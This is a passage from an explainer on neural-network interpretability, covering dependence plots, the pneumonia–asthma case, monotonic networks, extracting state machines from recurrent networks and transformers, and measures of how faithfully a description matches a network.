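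*Accumulated local effects* measure how the output responds to small changes in x₁. The analyst divides the scale of x₁ into short intervals. For each record in an interval, the analyst calculates how much the output changes when x₁ moves from the lower end of the interval to the upper end. The analyst then averages the changes within each interval and plots the running total of these averages from left to right.

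| Plot | x₂ unrelated to x₁ | x₂ always has the same sign as x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | flat | flat |
| Individual curves | half rise, half fall | half rise, half fall |
| Accumulated local effects | flat | falls until x₁ = 0, then rises |

In the right-hand column, a record with a positive x₁ never has a negative x₂. The output on real records is therefore the absolute value of x₁, and only accumulated local effects show this V shape. The partial dependence plot is flat because half the outputs in each average come from combinations that never occur. If the inputs are unrelated, accumulated local effects cancel out too, and only the individual curves show that x₁ matters.

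Outside its faulty region, the alarm network's output seems to fall as pressure rises and not to depend on temperature. Both relations fail inside the region, where a rise in pressure can turn the alarm back on and, at pressure 6.1, a rise in temperature from 94 to 96 degrees turns it off.

A partial dependence plot for pressure would be at 1 up to pressure 7 and at 0 above it, apart from a notch 0.2 wide where it dips to 0.95. The plot for temperature would stay at 0.70 up to 95 degrees and drop to 0.68 above that. An engineer could easily mistake either dip for noise. The notch would not appear at all if the plotting program evaluated pressures at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and so on, because it would skip from 5.75 to 6.25. Accumulated local effects with interval ends at 5.5 and 6.5 would also miss the notch, because the alarm is on at both ends at every temperature.

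Individual curves show the full depth of the fault. Of 100 pressure curves at evenly spread temperatures, 5 would drop to 0 in the notch. To see this, the engineer would still need a fine enough grid of pressures, some records above 95 degrees, and a plot in which the other 95 lines did not cover those 5.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

A qualitative relation can also reveal an error. In the mid-1990s, a research project in the United States trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, while logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the inputs, reached 0.77. AUC is the chance that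 a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

A less accurate rule-learning program produced the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because these patients usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than the general population's. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the intensive care that lowered these patients' risk.

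The researchers inferred that the networks must have learned the asthma relation because they were trained on the same data, but nobody read it from the networks themselves. The researchers knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma input, but they could not tell what else might need correcting. For example, pregnant patients might also have received intensive treatment and so appeared safe. They chose logistic regression because, although it had also learned that asthma lowers risk, they could see the weight and change it.

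Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with data on 14,199 patients and a model that people can read:

g(expected outcome) = constant + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The function g converts a probability into log odds, a scale on which adding 1 multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. Each function fⱼ depends on one input and can be drawn as a curve, while each fᵢⱼ depends on two and can be drawn as a heat map. The model included 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs. The curves and heat maps are the model itself, so they have perfect fidelity. The model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two less readable methods. The 2015 comparison did not include a neural network, but according to the conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the readable model performs as well as the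 best networks from the 1990s.

The asthma relation appeared again, and doctors could remove it by deleting or redrawing one term. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two relations the 1990s project had missed. The researchers suspected that earlier and more aggressive care also explained these relations, but had not confirmed it.

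Accuracy on test patients would not have exposed the asthma error, because those patients had received the same care as the patients in the training data. The sign of the relation exposed the error because doctors expected the opposite sign. It also helped that the relation applied to asthmatic patients in general. If it had held only for asthmatics in a narrow range of ages and blood pressures, it would have needed a term with three inputs, and this model has none.

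The curves also show detail that "risk rises with age" leaves out. Predicted risk is flat from 18 to 50, climbs slowly until 66, climbs quickly until 90 and then levels off. It dips above 100, but the researchers attribute the dip to chance because there are so few patients of that age. The heat map for age and cancer shows a real case of the x₁ × x₂ example. Risk rises with age among patients without cancer but declines with age among those with cancer, probably because childhood and adult cancers differ.

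In one curve, the model gives about the same risk for all heart rates from 40 to 120, but the data contain no recorded rates in that range. Staff had apparently entered 0 for every patient whose heart rate was normal. The curve therefore describes the model accurately in that range but provides no evidence about patients.

### Networks that are monotonic by design

Engineers can avoid searching for reversals by building a network that cannot have any. Kay and Ungar did this for qualitative simulation in *Deriving Monotonic Function Envelopes from Observations* (1993). They knew, for example, that the flow out of a tank rises with the water level, but not by how much. Their network had one hidden layer. For each input that the output should rise with, they required the weight into each hidden neuron, multiplied by the weight from that neuron to the output, to be zero or more. Raising the input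 then cannot lower the output through any of the neurons. They fitted such networks to measurements from a draining plastic tank and calculated bands meant to contain the true curves with 95% probability. They gave these bands to the simulator QSIM, and its predicted range for the water level over time contained all of the measurements.

Sill's *Monotonic Networks* (1997) used a different design. Sill was apparently unaware of the earlier work, since he believed his was the first published model that could enforce monotonicity. The network computes many weighted sums of its inputs and arranges them in groups. It takes the largest sum in each group and outputs the smallest of these maxima. Sill wrote each weight as eᶻ, which is positive for any z. Raising an input therefore cannot lower any sum, so it cannot lower any group's maximum or the final output. If the output should fall as an input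 rises, that input's weights are −eᶻ instead. Sill proved that a large enough network of this kind can approximate any continuous monotonic function as closely as desired, provided the function's slopes stay within a limit.

One would expect the restriction to reduce accuracy. Sill tested it on 196 corporate bonds, using ten financial ratios to predict each bond's credit rating on a 16-step scale. He repeated the test with 200 different splits into 150 training bonds and 46 test bonds.

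| Model | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3.45 | 4.09 |
| Ordinary network, 8 hidden neurons | 0.65 | 5.56 |
| Best ordinary network, training stopped early | 2.14 | 3.77 |
| Best monotonic network | 2.44 | 3.43 |

The monotonic network fitted the training bonds less closely than the ordinary networks but predicted new ones better. With so few examples, an ordinary network can learn changes in a relation's direction that only reflect noise, and the constraint prevents this. The gain depends on the true relation being roughly monotonic, as it plausibly is for profit and credit rating. In the pneumonia model, risk is lowest at body temperatures from 36 to 40 °C and higher on both sides. A network with a monotonic relation to body temperature would have to be wrong about patients either above or below that range.

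If the alarm network were constrained so that its output never rose with pressure, the faulty region could not exist in its present form. An alarm at pressure 6.3 and 97 degrees would guarantee an alarm at 6.1 and 97 degrees. But the network could still give no alarm at any pressure above 6.0 when the temperature exceeds 95, a fault that is five times as large and still monotonic. The constraint makes "never rises with pressure" an exact description, but it does not ensure that the landmark is correct.

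Combining exactness with the freedom of a modern network is harder. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2019), in *MonoNet*, leave the first layers unconstrained and enforce monotonicity only from a chosen inner layer to the output. In their tests, that layer had three neurons, whose values they treat as features. They compared MonoNet with a decision tree and a simple scoring system on five data sets. MonoNet was the most accurate on three, including one on income, where it scored 84.3% against the tree's 82.2%. It came second on one and last on the other. The comparison has no unconstrained network, so it does not show how the constraint affected accuracy.

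The guarantee also applies only from an inner layer onwards, so it puts no limit on how the output responds to the original inputs. This follows from Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez's own argument that MonoNet loses no expressive power because the last layer of any ordinary network already has a monotonic relation to the layer before it. To interpret one feature in the income network, they looked at the people who scored highest and lowest on it. Most of the high scorers were women who had never married, and most of the low scorers were married men. The predicted chance of a high income always falls as this feature rises. But to find out what happens when a person's working hours rise, one must first work out how working hours affect all three features, and the guarantee doesn't restrict those effects.

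## How is a network that reads sequences turned into a state machine?

Many networks read a sequence, such as a sentence or an hour of sensor readings, and their output depends on the order of what they have read. A *recurrent* network reads one symbol at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, called its state, and after each symbol it calculates a new one:

new state = g(old state, symbol).

A second function turns the state into an output, such as "accept" or "reject". The state may contain hundreds of numbers that can vary continuously, so nobody can list all the states.

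A *finite automaton*, or state machine, works in the same way but has only a few states. It has a start state, a table that gives the next state for every state and symbol, and an output for each state. Suppose a recurrent version of the alarm network reads the pressure once a minute as L (LOW) or H (HIGH). It should turn the alarm on after three LOW readings in a row and then leave it on. A machine with four states can do this. The alarm is on in one state, and the other three are for when the machine has just read zero, one or two LOW readings in a row. Each of the machine's states stands for a region of the network's states, much as a qualitative value stands for an interval of numbers. To extract the machine, an engineer has to find these regions.

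### Regions chosen in advance

The simplest approach is to divide the network's state space into boxes. *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) divides the range of each neuron into *q* equal intervals, so a network with *N* neurons has *q*ᴺ boxes. Its worked example is a two-neuron network that rejects any sequence containing three 0s in a row, which is the alarm task with different symbols. With *q* = 3, this network has nine boxes.

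The program begins in the box that contains the network's initial state. It feeds the network a 0 and a 1, notes which boxes the network lands in, and continues from each new box. When it reaches a box it has already visited, it draws an arrow to that box and goes no further. In the example, it visits six of the nine boxes. A standard procedure then merges any machine states that give the same outputs for every later input.

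The result depends on *q*, which the engineer has to choose beforehand. Omlin and Giles extracted three different machines from a single network by setting *q* to 3, 6 and 8. All three were correct on the 1,000 training sequences, but only the smallest was correct on every other sequence. Omlin and Giles recommend choosing the smallest machine that fits the training data.

That rule finds the state machine that labelled the data, which may behave differently from the network. Omlin and Giles tested 25 networks on sequences of 1,000 symbols, far longer than any in training. On average, the networks were wrong on 4.59% of the sequences and the smallest machines on 0.02%, so the networks and machines must have disagreed on at least 4.5% of them.

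*A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, by Das and Mozer, explains how such gaps arise. A network's state can drift a little with each symbol until, on a long sequence, it crosses into a region that belongs to a different machine state. Ordinary training also does nothing to keep states with the same role close together, so a program that groups them afterwards may group the wrong ones. Das and Mozer built the grouping into the training, and their networks made fewer errors on new sequences.

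A fixed grid is impractical for larger networks. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) tested a grid with two intervals per neuron, which gave at least 2⁵⁰ boxes, about a quadrillion. After 1,000 seconds, the state machines were unfinished, often had more than 60,000 states, and covered almost no sequences of 1,000 symbols.

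Clustering doesn't need a grid. The engineer records the states the network passes through, and an algorithm such as k-means sorts them into *k* groups of nearby states. The engineer still has to choose *k*, and *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks* warns that limiting the number of groups can lower fidelity.

### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that these extraction methods can return a state machine that the network does not implement. In automata theory, two states are the same if and only if they produce the same outputs for all possible future inputs. The methods instead group states that lie close together, and two very close states can still produce different outputs for the same future inputs.

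In one of Kolen's examples, a system's state is a single number between 0 and 1. At each step the system doubles the number and drops any whole part, so 0.8 becomes 0.6. An observer sees only A, B or C, depending on which third of the range the number is in. If the system starts at 0.100, the first nine outputs are AABCBABCB. If it starts at 0.101, they are AABCBABCC. The gap between the two numbers doubles at every step, and by the ninth output they are in different thirds.

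Kolen showed that a recurrent network can behave the same way. His network had three state neurons, and its output was A if the first neuron was negative and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 states, all within 0.01 of a central point. Any extraction program would probably have put these states in one group. After one step, all 1,000 still gave the same output. At the seventh step they began to give different outputs, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the full range of states the network visits.

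Smaller regions would only delay this. The extracted machine would eventually have a state from which the same input can lead to different states, even though the network is deterministic. Kolen adds that telling a small machine with random transitions from a large one without them is very difficult and probably intractable.

He also argued that the observer's categories can determine what kind of machine a system appears to be. For example, an observer might watch a white dot on a wheel that turns at a constant speed, and at regular intervals write *r* if the dot is on the right and *l* if it is on the left. Each turn produces a run of *r*s followed by a run of *l*s, and the lengths of the two runs differ by at most one. If the observer collects such records from wheels of many speeds, a machine that recognises them has to check that the two runs are nearly equal in length, however long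 they are. A finite automaton cannot do this because it would need extra states for every additional length, so the task requires a more powerful type of machine. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the task requires an even more powerful type, although the wheels are the same.

Kolen made an exception for engineers who train a network only to find a state machine and then throw the network away. For them, the network's behaviour doesn't matter. The smallest machines that Omlin and Giles extracted suit this purpose well, since they were more accurate than the original networks.

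*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tested part of the objection by training networks on the Tomita grammars, seven small benchmark languages made of 0s and 1s, and extracting machines with k-means. For each language, it used 10 random starting states and every *k* from 3 to 15. With the type of network that Omlin and Giles had used, the starting state affected the results strongly when *k* was small but hardly at all when *k* was large. On average, 75% of the machines were exactly right, with a range of 50% to 100% across the languages.

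These results show that extraction can be stable for small languages that the network has learned well. They do not rule out the slow separation of nearby states. "Exactly right" here means that the machine matches the language, and the machine was not checked against the network. Wang and colleagues measured fidelity in a separate test, after mislabelling four training sequences. Most machines still matched their networks closely, but one machine agreed with its network on only 40% of the test sequences, even though the network classified 99% of them correctly.

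### Splitting a region when it proves too coarse

The apparent randomness that Kolen described can be a sign that a region is too large. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici use a program called CrySSMEx, which starts by treating everything as a single state. It splits a state whenever that state leads to different outputs, or when the same input leads from it to different next states. It also merges states that it cannot tell apart.

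They applied it to a network with 1,000 recurrent neurons that predicts the next word in a language of 30 words. After one round of splitting, the machine had five states and was easy to read. It showed that the network almost always predicts "that" after a noun. But it also allowed the sentence to end after "woman" where the grammar forbids it, an error the network never made on these sentences. The machine had combined two different situations in one state, so it allowed a continuation that was valid in only one of them. QSIM predicts spurious swings of a frictionless spring for a similar reason.

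Further splitting removed such errors, and the program stopped after 38 rounds with a machine that reproduced all the recorded behaviour but was very hard to read. Jacobsson and colleagues suggest that users pick a machine from an early round if they want one that is easy to understand and from a late round if they want fidelity. Either way, the machine reflects only the network's behaviour on the 200 sentences the researchers fed to it.

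### Learning a machine by asking questions

Weiss and colleagues let the program choose its own inputs. They used L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* builds a state machine by putting two kinds of question to a "teacher", in this case the network:

- A *membership query* asks whether the network accepts a particular sequence.
- An *equivalence query* asks whether a proposed machine matches the network on every sequence. If it does not, the answer must include a *counterexample*, a concrete input on which the two disagree.

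L* keeps the answers to its membership queries in a table. Each row is a sequence the network might have read so far, and each column is a possible continuation. For the recurrent alarm network, L* begins with short sequences such as L and H. The network gives no alarm after any of them, so L* proposes a machine with one state that never gives an alarm. LLL is a counterexample, because the network does give an alarm after it. L* then adds the counterexample's shorter endings, L and LL, as new columns.

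| Readings so far | Nothing more | then L | then LL |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | silent | silent | silent |
| H | silent | silent | silent |
| L | silent | silent | alarm |
| LL | silent | alarm | alarm |
| LLL | alarm | alarm | alarm |

Rows with the same entries count as one state, so "none" and H share a state and the machine has four states. Kolen insisted on this definition of a state, but L* applies it only to the continuations it has tried.

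Anyone can answer a membership query by running the network. An equivalence query is much harder because there are infinitely many sequences. Weiss and colleagues answer it approximately, by comparing the L* machine with a second, rougher hypothesis about the network, which consists of regions of the network's states. The comparison works as follows:

1. Begin with all of the network's states in one region.
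2. Feed the same sequences to the network and the L* machine, shortest first. Record the region and the machine state that each sequence reaches, and do not continue from a region already explored.
3. If the network and the machine give different outputs for a sequence, return that sequence to L* as a counterexample.
4. If one region corresponds to two different machine states, find a continuation after which the machine's outputs for those two states differ. Run the network on both extended sequences. If the machine is wrong about either, return that sequence as a counterexample. If it is right about both, split the region and start the comparison again.
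5. If the exploration ends without a conflict, accept the machine.

In the alarm example, the sequences H and L both lead to the single starting region, but the four-state machine puts them in different states. When LL is added to each, the machine is silent after HLL and gives an alarm after LLL. The network does the same, so the machine is right to separate H and L, and the region is too coarse because it groups them together.

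To split a region, the program fits a curved boundary around one of the conflicting network states, which adds one region. The first split is much finer, producing up to 1,024 regions, because the program might otherwise accept a tiny, wrong machine. For the same reason, the researchers supply one accepted and one rejected sequence at the start.

Every counterexample is genuine, because the network has processed it. Concrete inputs required every state in the final machine, whereas a fixed grid can create states that reflect only where its lines fall. Refining by counterexample can also be used for descriptions other than state machines.

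### Errors in networks with perfect test scores

Weiss and colleagues trained two recurrent networks to recognise balanced parentheses among the letters a to z, meaning that every opening parenthesis has a matching closing one. The training sequences had up to 11 levels of nesting. Each network had its own set of more than 44,000 training sequences and classified all of them correctly.

L*'s first machine could handle only shallow nesting. Each counterexample then added roughly one level, until the machines could handle eight. For one of the networks, the second-to-last counterexample was instead an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted. Finding it took about 11 seconds.

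The researchers also tried answering the equivalence queries with random sequences. In 400 seconds, this produced machines that handled only two or three levels of nesting and did not find the network's error. Random sequences almost never contain deep, balanced nesting. With 28 symbols, the chance that eight random symbols form four opening parentheses followed by four closing ones is about 1 in 378 billion. Clustering with k-means did little better. Its machines roughly followed the rule to a depth of three but also accepted some unbalanced sequences.

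Three other networks scored 100% on both their training data and 2,000 test sequences. The method found simple sequences that each of them wrongly accepted.

| Task | Training sequences | Wrongly accepted | Last machine within 400 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | 40,000 | 25.net | 134 states |
| The digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters among them | 20,000 | aca11 | 118 states |
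| Lists in square brackets | 20,000 | lists with no closing bracket | 441 states |

In the digit task, L* found the exact machine for the intended language in under 10 seconds. An engineer who compared this machine with the 2,000 test sequences would have found complete agreement and stopped. Another 85 seconds of searching showed that the machine did not describe the network correctly, because the network also accepts "aca11", which contains no digit other than 1.

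The final machines for the digit and list tasks agreed with their networks on all the training sequences and on at least 99.9% of random sequences of every length tested. But people would learn little from reading 441 states, and the search had not finished. The short counterexamples were more useful. The email machine did little better than chance on the training sequences, even with 134 states.

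### When both hypotheses are wrong

Weiss and colleagues report that for some networks, extraction takes a long time and produces a machine with more than 30,000 states. They therefore set a time or size limit and keep the last machine L* generated. L* does not tolerate noise, so if a network has learned its task imperfectly, it adds states to account for every irregularity.

Even if the process finishes, the result may be wrong. The researchers state that agreement between the L* machine and the regions does not prove that either is equivalent to the network. The program follows only one network state from each region and assumes that the others behave the same way. In one of 54 tests on randomly generated languages, the L* machine and the regions agreed on a two-state machine, although the network had been trained on a language that needs five states. The researchers describe this machine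 as a poor match for the network.

The program can miss a fault in the alarm network, such as ignoring the next three LOW readings after 20 or more HIGH readings in a row. If the network's state after one HIGH reading falls in the same region as its starting state, the program stops exploring there and never tries a second. The L* machine and the regions then agree on the correct four states, so the program accepts a machine that lacks the fault.

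Random testing would probably miss the fault too. If HIGH and LOW are equally likely, fewer than 1 in 100,000 random sequences of 100 readings contain 20 HIGH readings followed by three LOW ones. But in a plant where the pressure is nearly always HIGH, most real emergencies would begin this way.

### State machines from transformers

Transformers have replaced recurrent networks in most work on language. A transformer does not carry a state from one symbol to the next, because it has direct access to all the earlier symbols. Adriaensen and Maene (2024) still apply the 2018 method to transformers in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, using the numbers just before the output layer as the state. They extend L* to *Moore machines*, finite automata that give each state one of any number of outputs instead of only "accept" or "reject".

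A rival approach first trains a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, then extracts a state machine from the imitation. A drawback of this approach is that the regions belong to the imitation, so the machine is not aligned with the transformer's own states.

Adriaensen and Maene trained one-layer transformers on sequences of 32 symbols and tested them on sequences of 100. For five of the seven languages, the method recovered the exact target machine from the transformers of all three training runs, usually in about 0.2 seconds. It also recovered the target in two of the three runs on Parity, the language of sequences with an odd number of 1s. But these transformers had not learned Parity. On average they made their first mistake after about 17 symbols, and near the end of the long sequences they were no more accurate than chance.

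The Parity machines agreed with the transformers on only about half of those late positions. Adriaensen and Maene say this is because the transformers failed to learn the language, and they conclude that the method works whenever the transformer has learned its task. This is a serious limitation for someone who wants to know what the transformer does. The search had checked only short sequences, on which the transformer was still correct, so the extracted machine was a perfect Parity counter. In the remaining run, the search hit its 30-second limit. This usually happens when a transformer's behaviour breaks down on longer sequences, and such runs return a large machine.

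The method was more informative about transformers trained only on accepted sequences. Many languages need a *garbage state*, which the machine enters after a fatal error and can never leave. In the language that contains only 1s, any 0 is such an error. Accepted sequences never pass through the garbage state, so the transformers did not learn it. The extracted machines also lacked it and matched the transformers at every position tested, so they showed why these transformers failed on sequences that contained a 0. For a language with two levels of nested brackets, however, all three searches ran out of time.

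A common way of scoring such transformers can hide the missing state. The transformer predicts at each position which symbols could come next, and it rejects a sequence as soon as a symbol is not among its predictions. Later predictions don't affect the score, so a transformer can get a perfect score even if it has learned a different language from the intended one.

A finite automaton can track nested brackets only to a fixed depth. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, extract a type of grammar without this limit, because it corresponds to a machine that can store open brackets on a stack. Their method needs only yes-or-no answers from the network, so it works on transformers as well as recurrent networks. It uses random sampling in place of an equivalence query, which would check whether the grammar and the network agree on every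 input. Sampling can bound how often they disagree but cannot rule out rare disagreements. For example, 3,000 samples without a disagreement give 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% for inputs drawn in the same way.

da Silva and Yovine also found a blind spot in the earlier method on which theirs is based. It queried the network only on well-formed sequences, so it could not have found an error like the unbalanced parentheses that the 2018 network accepted. Their version also runs the network on sequences outside that set and estimates how far its behaviour departs from any grammar of this type.

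## How is the lost detail measured?

When outputs are categories, fidelity is the share of inputs for which the description gives the same output as the network. The description "alarm if pressure is LOW" has a fidelity of 99.9% on evenly spread readings.

Counting exact matches makes little sense for numerical outputs, because a predicted risk of 31% is nearly right if the network's figure is 30%. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) uses two other measures, both based on a loss, a formula that gives the weight of each difference. Average loss is the mean loss over the inputs, and coverage is the share of inputs on which the loss stays within a chosen tolerance.

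Average error and largest error can rank descriptions differently. Suppose a network predicts a risk for each of 1,000 patients. Description A is wrong by 1 percentage point for 999 patients and by 80 points for the last one, while description B is wrong by 1.08 points for everyone. A has a slightly lower average error, at 1.079 points, but its largest error is 80 points, compared with 1.08 for B.

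| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 1.08 points | 1.08 points |
| Root mean squared error | 2.72 points | 1.08 points |
| Coverage, tolerance of 5 points | 99.9% | 100% |
| Worst-case error | 80 points | 1.08 points |

Squaring gives A's one large error more weight, but a reader still couldn't tell from a root mean squared error of 2.72 points that there was an error of 80.

### Average error and worst-case error

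Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define the worst case as

max D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C.

Here f is the model being examined, f₀ is a reference model that experts regard as safe, and D measures how far apart two outputs are. C contains every input the model could receive, however unlikely, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27 °C. The same formula can also compare a network with its description.

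If an alarm counts as 1 and silence as 0, the engineer's summary has an average error of 0.001 and a worst-case error of 1, the largest possible. An average limits how common large errors are, but not how large they are. An error of size M on a share p of the inputs adds only p × M to the average, so the average can stay small however large M is, provided p is small enough. An average of 0.001 means that errors of 0.5 or more affect at most 0.2% of inputs. If the faulty region shrank to a tenth of its size, the average would fall to 0.0001 and the worst case would still be 1. A small average could bound the worst case only if something else limited how sharply the outputs change, but an alarm's output jumps directly between 0 and 1.

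For two decision trees, Wei and colleagues compute the worst-case deviation exactly by comparing the outputs of every pair of overlapping leaves. The alarm network's five-leaf tree and the engineer's two-leaf summary have five such pairs, and the outputs differ in one of them. The size of the faulty region doesn't affect the result. However, the method requires both models to be trees, and the researchers list neural networks among the open problems. They also warn that a large deviation is a reason to investigate, not proof of danger, since one model may have captured a useful pattern that the other lacks.

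### Loss in bits

Information theory offers a third measure, *conditional entropy*, which is the uncertainty about the network's output that remains once someone knows the description's output. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Without any description, the uncertainty is the ordinary entropy

H(N) = −Σ P(n) log₂ P(n),

where n runs over the network's possible outputs. On evenly spread readings, the network gives an alarm 69.9% of the time and silence 30.1%, so H(N) is 0.88 bits.

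With a description D, one calculates the entropy separately for each of its outputs d and takes the weighted average:

H(N | D) = Σ P(d) × H(N | D = d).

When pressure is HIGH, the network is always silent, so no uncertainty remains. When pressure is LOW, the network is silent on 1 reading in 700, which leaves 0.0156 bits of uncertainty. LOW covers 70% of the chart, so the average is 0.7 × 0.0156 = 0.011 bits. The summary loses 0.011 of the 0.88 bits, or about 1.2%.

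| Description | Fidelity | Worst-case error | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm if pressure is LOW, with the exception | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Alarm if pressure is LOW | 99.9% | 1 | 0.011 |
| Alarm if pressure is HIGH | 0.1% | 1 | 0.011 |
| Always an alarm | 69.9% | 1 | 0.88 |

The third description is wrong almost everywhere but loses no more information than the second, because anyone who knew it was backwards could reverse it. Conditional entropy measures how well the categories LOW and HIGH separate the network's outputs, regardless of which output the description assigns to each. Worst-case error has the opposite weakness, because it gives the useful second description the same score as the last one, which does not depend on the inputs.

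### Fidelity by class and by subgroup

In a well-run plant, the network might sound the alarm on only 1 reading in 1,000. The description "never an alarm" would then have a fidelity of 99.9%, the same as the engineer's summary on evenly spread readings. It would also lose the same 0.011 bits, but here that is all the information in the output. Measuring fidelity separately for each class reveals the problem, since it is 100% on readings where the network gives no alarm and 0% on readings where it does.

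Measuring fidelity separately for alarms and silences barely reveals the faulty region. On evenly spread readings, the engineer's summary matches all of the network's alarms and 99.7% of its silences, because nearly all silences occur at HIGH pressure. Smaller subgroups reveal more. Fidelity is 98% above 95 degrees, 95% at pressures from 6.0 to 6.2, and 0% where both conditions hold. But an engineer would need to know about the fault already to choose that last subgroup.

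When the inputs describe people, there are obvious subgroups to check. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared fidelity across groups defined by sex or race on four data sets. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between overall fidelity and fidelity for the group with the lowest fidelity, for three ways of describing a neural network. LIME fits a separate linear model around each case, while the decision tree and the additive model, which is a sum of one curve per input, each describe the whole network.

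| Prediction | Groups | LIME | Additive model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student passes the bar exam | 5, by race | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Income above $50,000 | 2, by sex | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | 2, by sex | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Defendant reoffends | 2, by race | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The 21.4-point gap arose even though LIME's overall fidelity was above 85%. The bar exam figures are high partly because the worst of five groups tends to lie further from the average than the worst of two. The worst-served group was not always the smallest. Extra training on poorly matched cases narrowed LIME's gaps on three data sets, but balancing the groups in the trees' training data did not consistently help.

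Such gaps can mislead someone who uses a description to judge whether a network is fair. Suppose a network approves loans for 50% of the applicants in each of two groups, while its surrogate approves 50% of one group and 40% of the other. An auditor who looked only at the surrogate would find a 10-point gap that the network does not have. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that this distortion equals the difference between the two groups' mean signed errors, in which errors in opposite directions cancel. A surrogate could therefore be wrong about many people in both groups and still show the right gap.

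### The linearity score

Fidelity also depends on the inputs someone chooses for the measurement. An engineer who tested the alarm summary only between 50 and 90 degrees would measure 100%. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a large effect of this kind with a measure called the *linearity score*:

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)).

Here f is a network with a numerical output and g is the linear model closest to it. The fraction is the mean squared difference between them, divided by the variance of the network's outputs. A score of 1 means the network is linear, and a score of 0 means g does no better than a constant. A network that learned the curve x sin x scored −0.01. The alarm network would score about 0.63, although one short rule describes it almost perfectly, so a low score shows only that the description should not be linear.

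Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only homes from the middle 80% of the income range. The linear surrogate's fidelity score was about 0.65 on such homes and 0.29 on the poorest tenth. Eshbaugh concludes that the network is much less linear on the poorest tenth. The score could also be low because the network's outputs vary less within that tenth, since a smaller variance lowers the score even if the errors stay the same size. On the richest tenth, the score was about 0.65, the same as on the middle range, but the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did on the richest tenth and worse on the middle range.

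A second experiment predicted medical insurance costs. The linear surrogate had a linearity score of 0.92, which looks like a close match. The table gives each model's R², the share of the variation in the true costs that the model accounts for.

| Model | R² against true costs |
|---|---|
| Network | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the data | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

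The network outperforms the simple model because it captures what a linear model cannot express. A linear surrogate must leave that out, however high its fidelity, so it cannot explain why the network predicts better.

It is harder to explain why the surrogate's R² is lower than the simple model's, at 0.67 compared with 0.78. If both were the best linear fits on the same population, the difference between them would be a linear correction that explains 0.11 of the 0.13 that the network leaves unexplained. Adding it to the network would raise the network's R² to 0.98. That seems implausibly high, so the surrogate's lower score may be partly due to the fitting procedure or a small test sample.

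### Faithful and plausible explanations

All of these measures compare outputs, but a description can also cover how the network produces them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning, and *plausible* if it convinces people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning the model never used.

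"Alarm if pressure is LOW" is the more plausible description of the alarm network because it is how an alarm should work. The version with the exception looks like a typing error, but it describes the network faithfully. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend against testing faithfulness with human opinions of an explanation or the correct answers to the task, because both compare the explanation with what the model should do rather than what it does.

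They also reject the idea that users making better decisions is evidence that an explanation reflects the system's reasoning. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

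Low fidelity is enough to show that a description is unfaithful. To infer from high fidelity that a description is faithful, we must assume that two models with the same outputs also compute them in the same way. This assumption is easy to violate. For example, two networks could both add three numbers, one starting with the first two and the other with the last two.

### Testing the inner steps

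Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use the addition example to introduce a test that can tell such networks apart. The hypothesis is a small model with named intermediate steps, here "first x + y, then add z". It is a *causal abstraction* of the network if each step corresponds to some group of neurons, and if changing those neurons has the same effect as changing the step. The test is an *interchange intervention*:

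1. Run the network on 4, 5, 6 and save the numbers at the place thought to hold x + y.
2. Run the network on 1, 2, 3, but replace the numbers at that place with the saved ones.
3. Compare the output with the prediction of the small model, which is (4 + 5) + 3 = 12.

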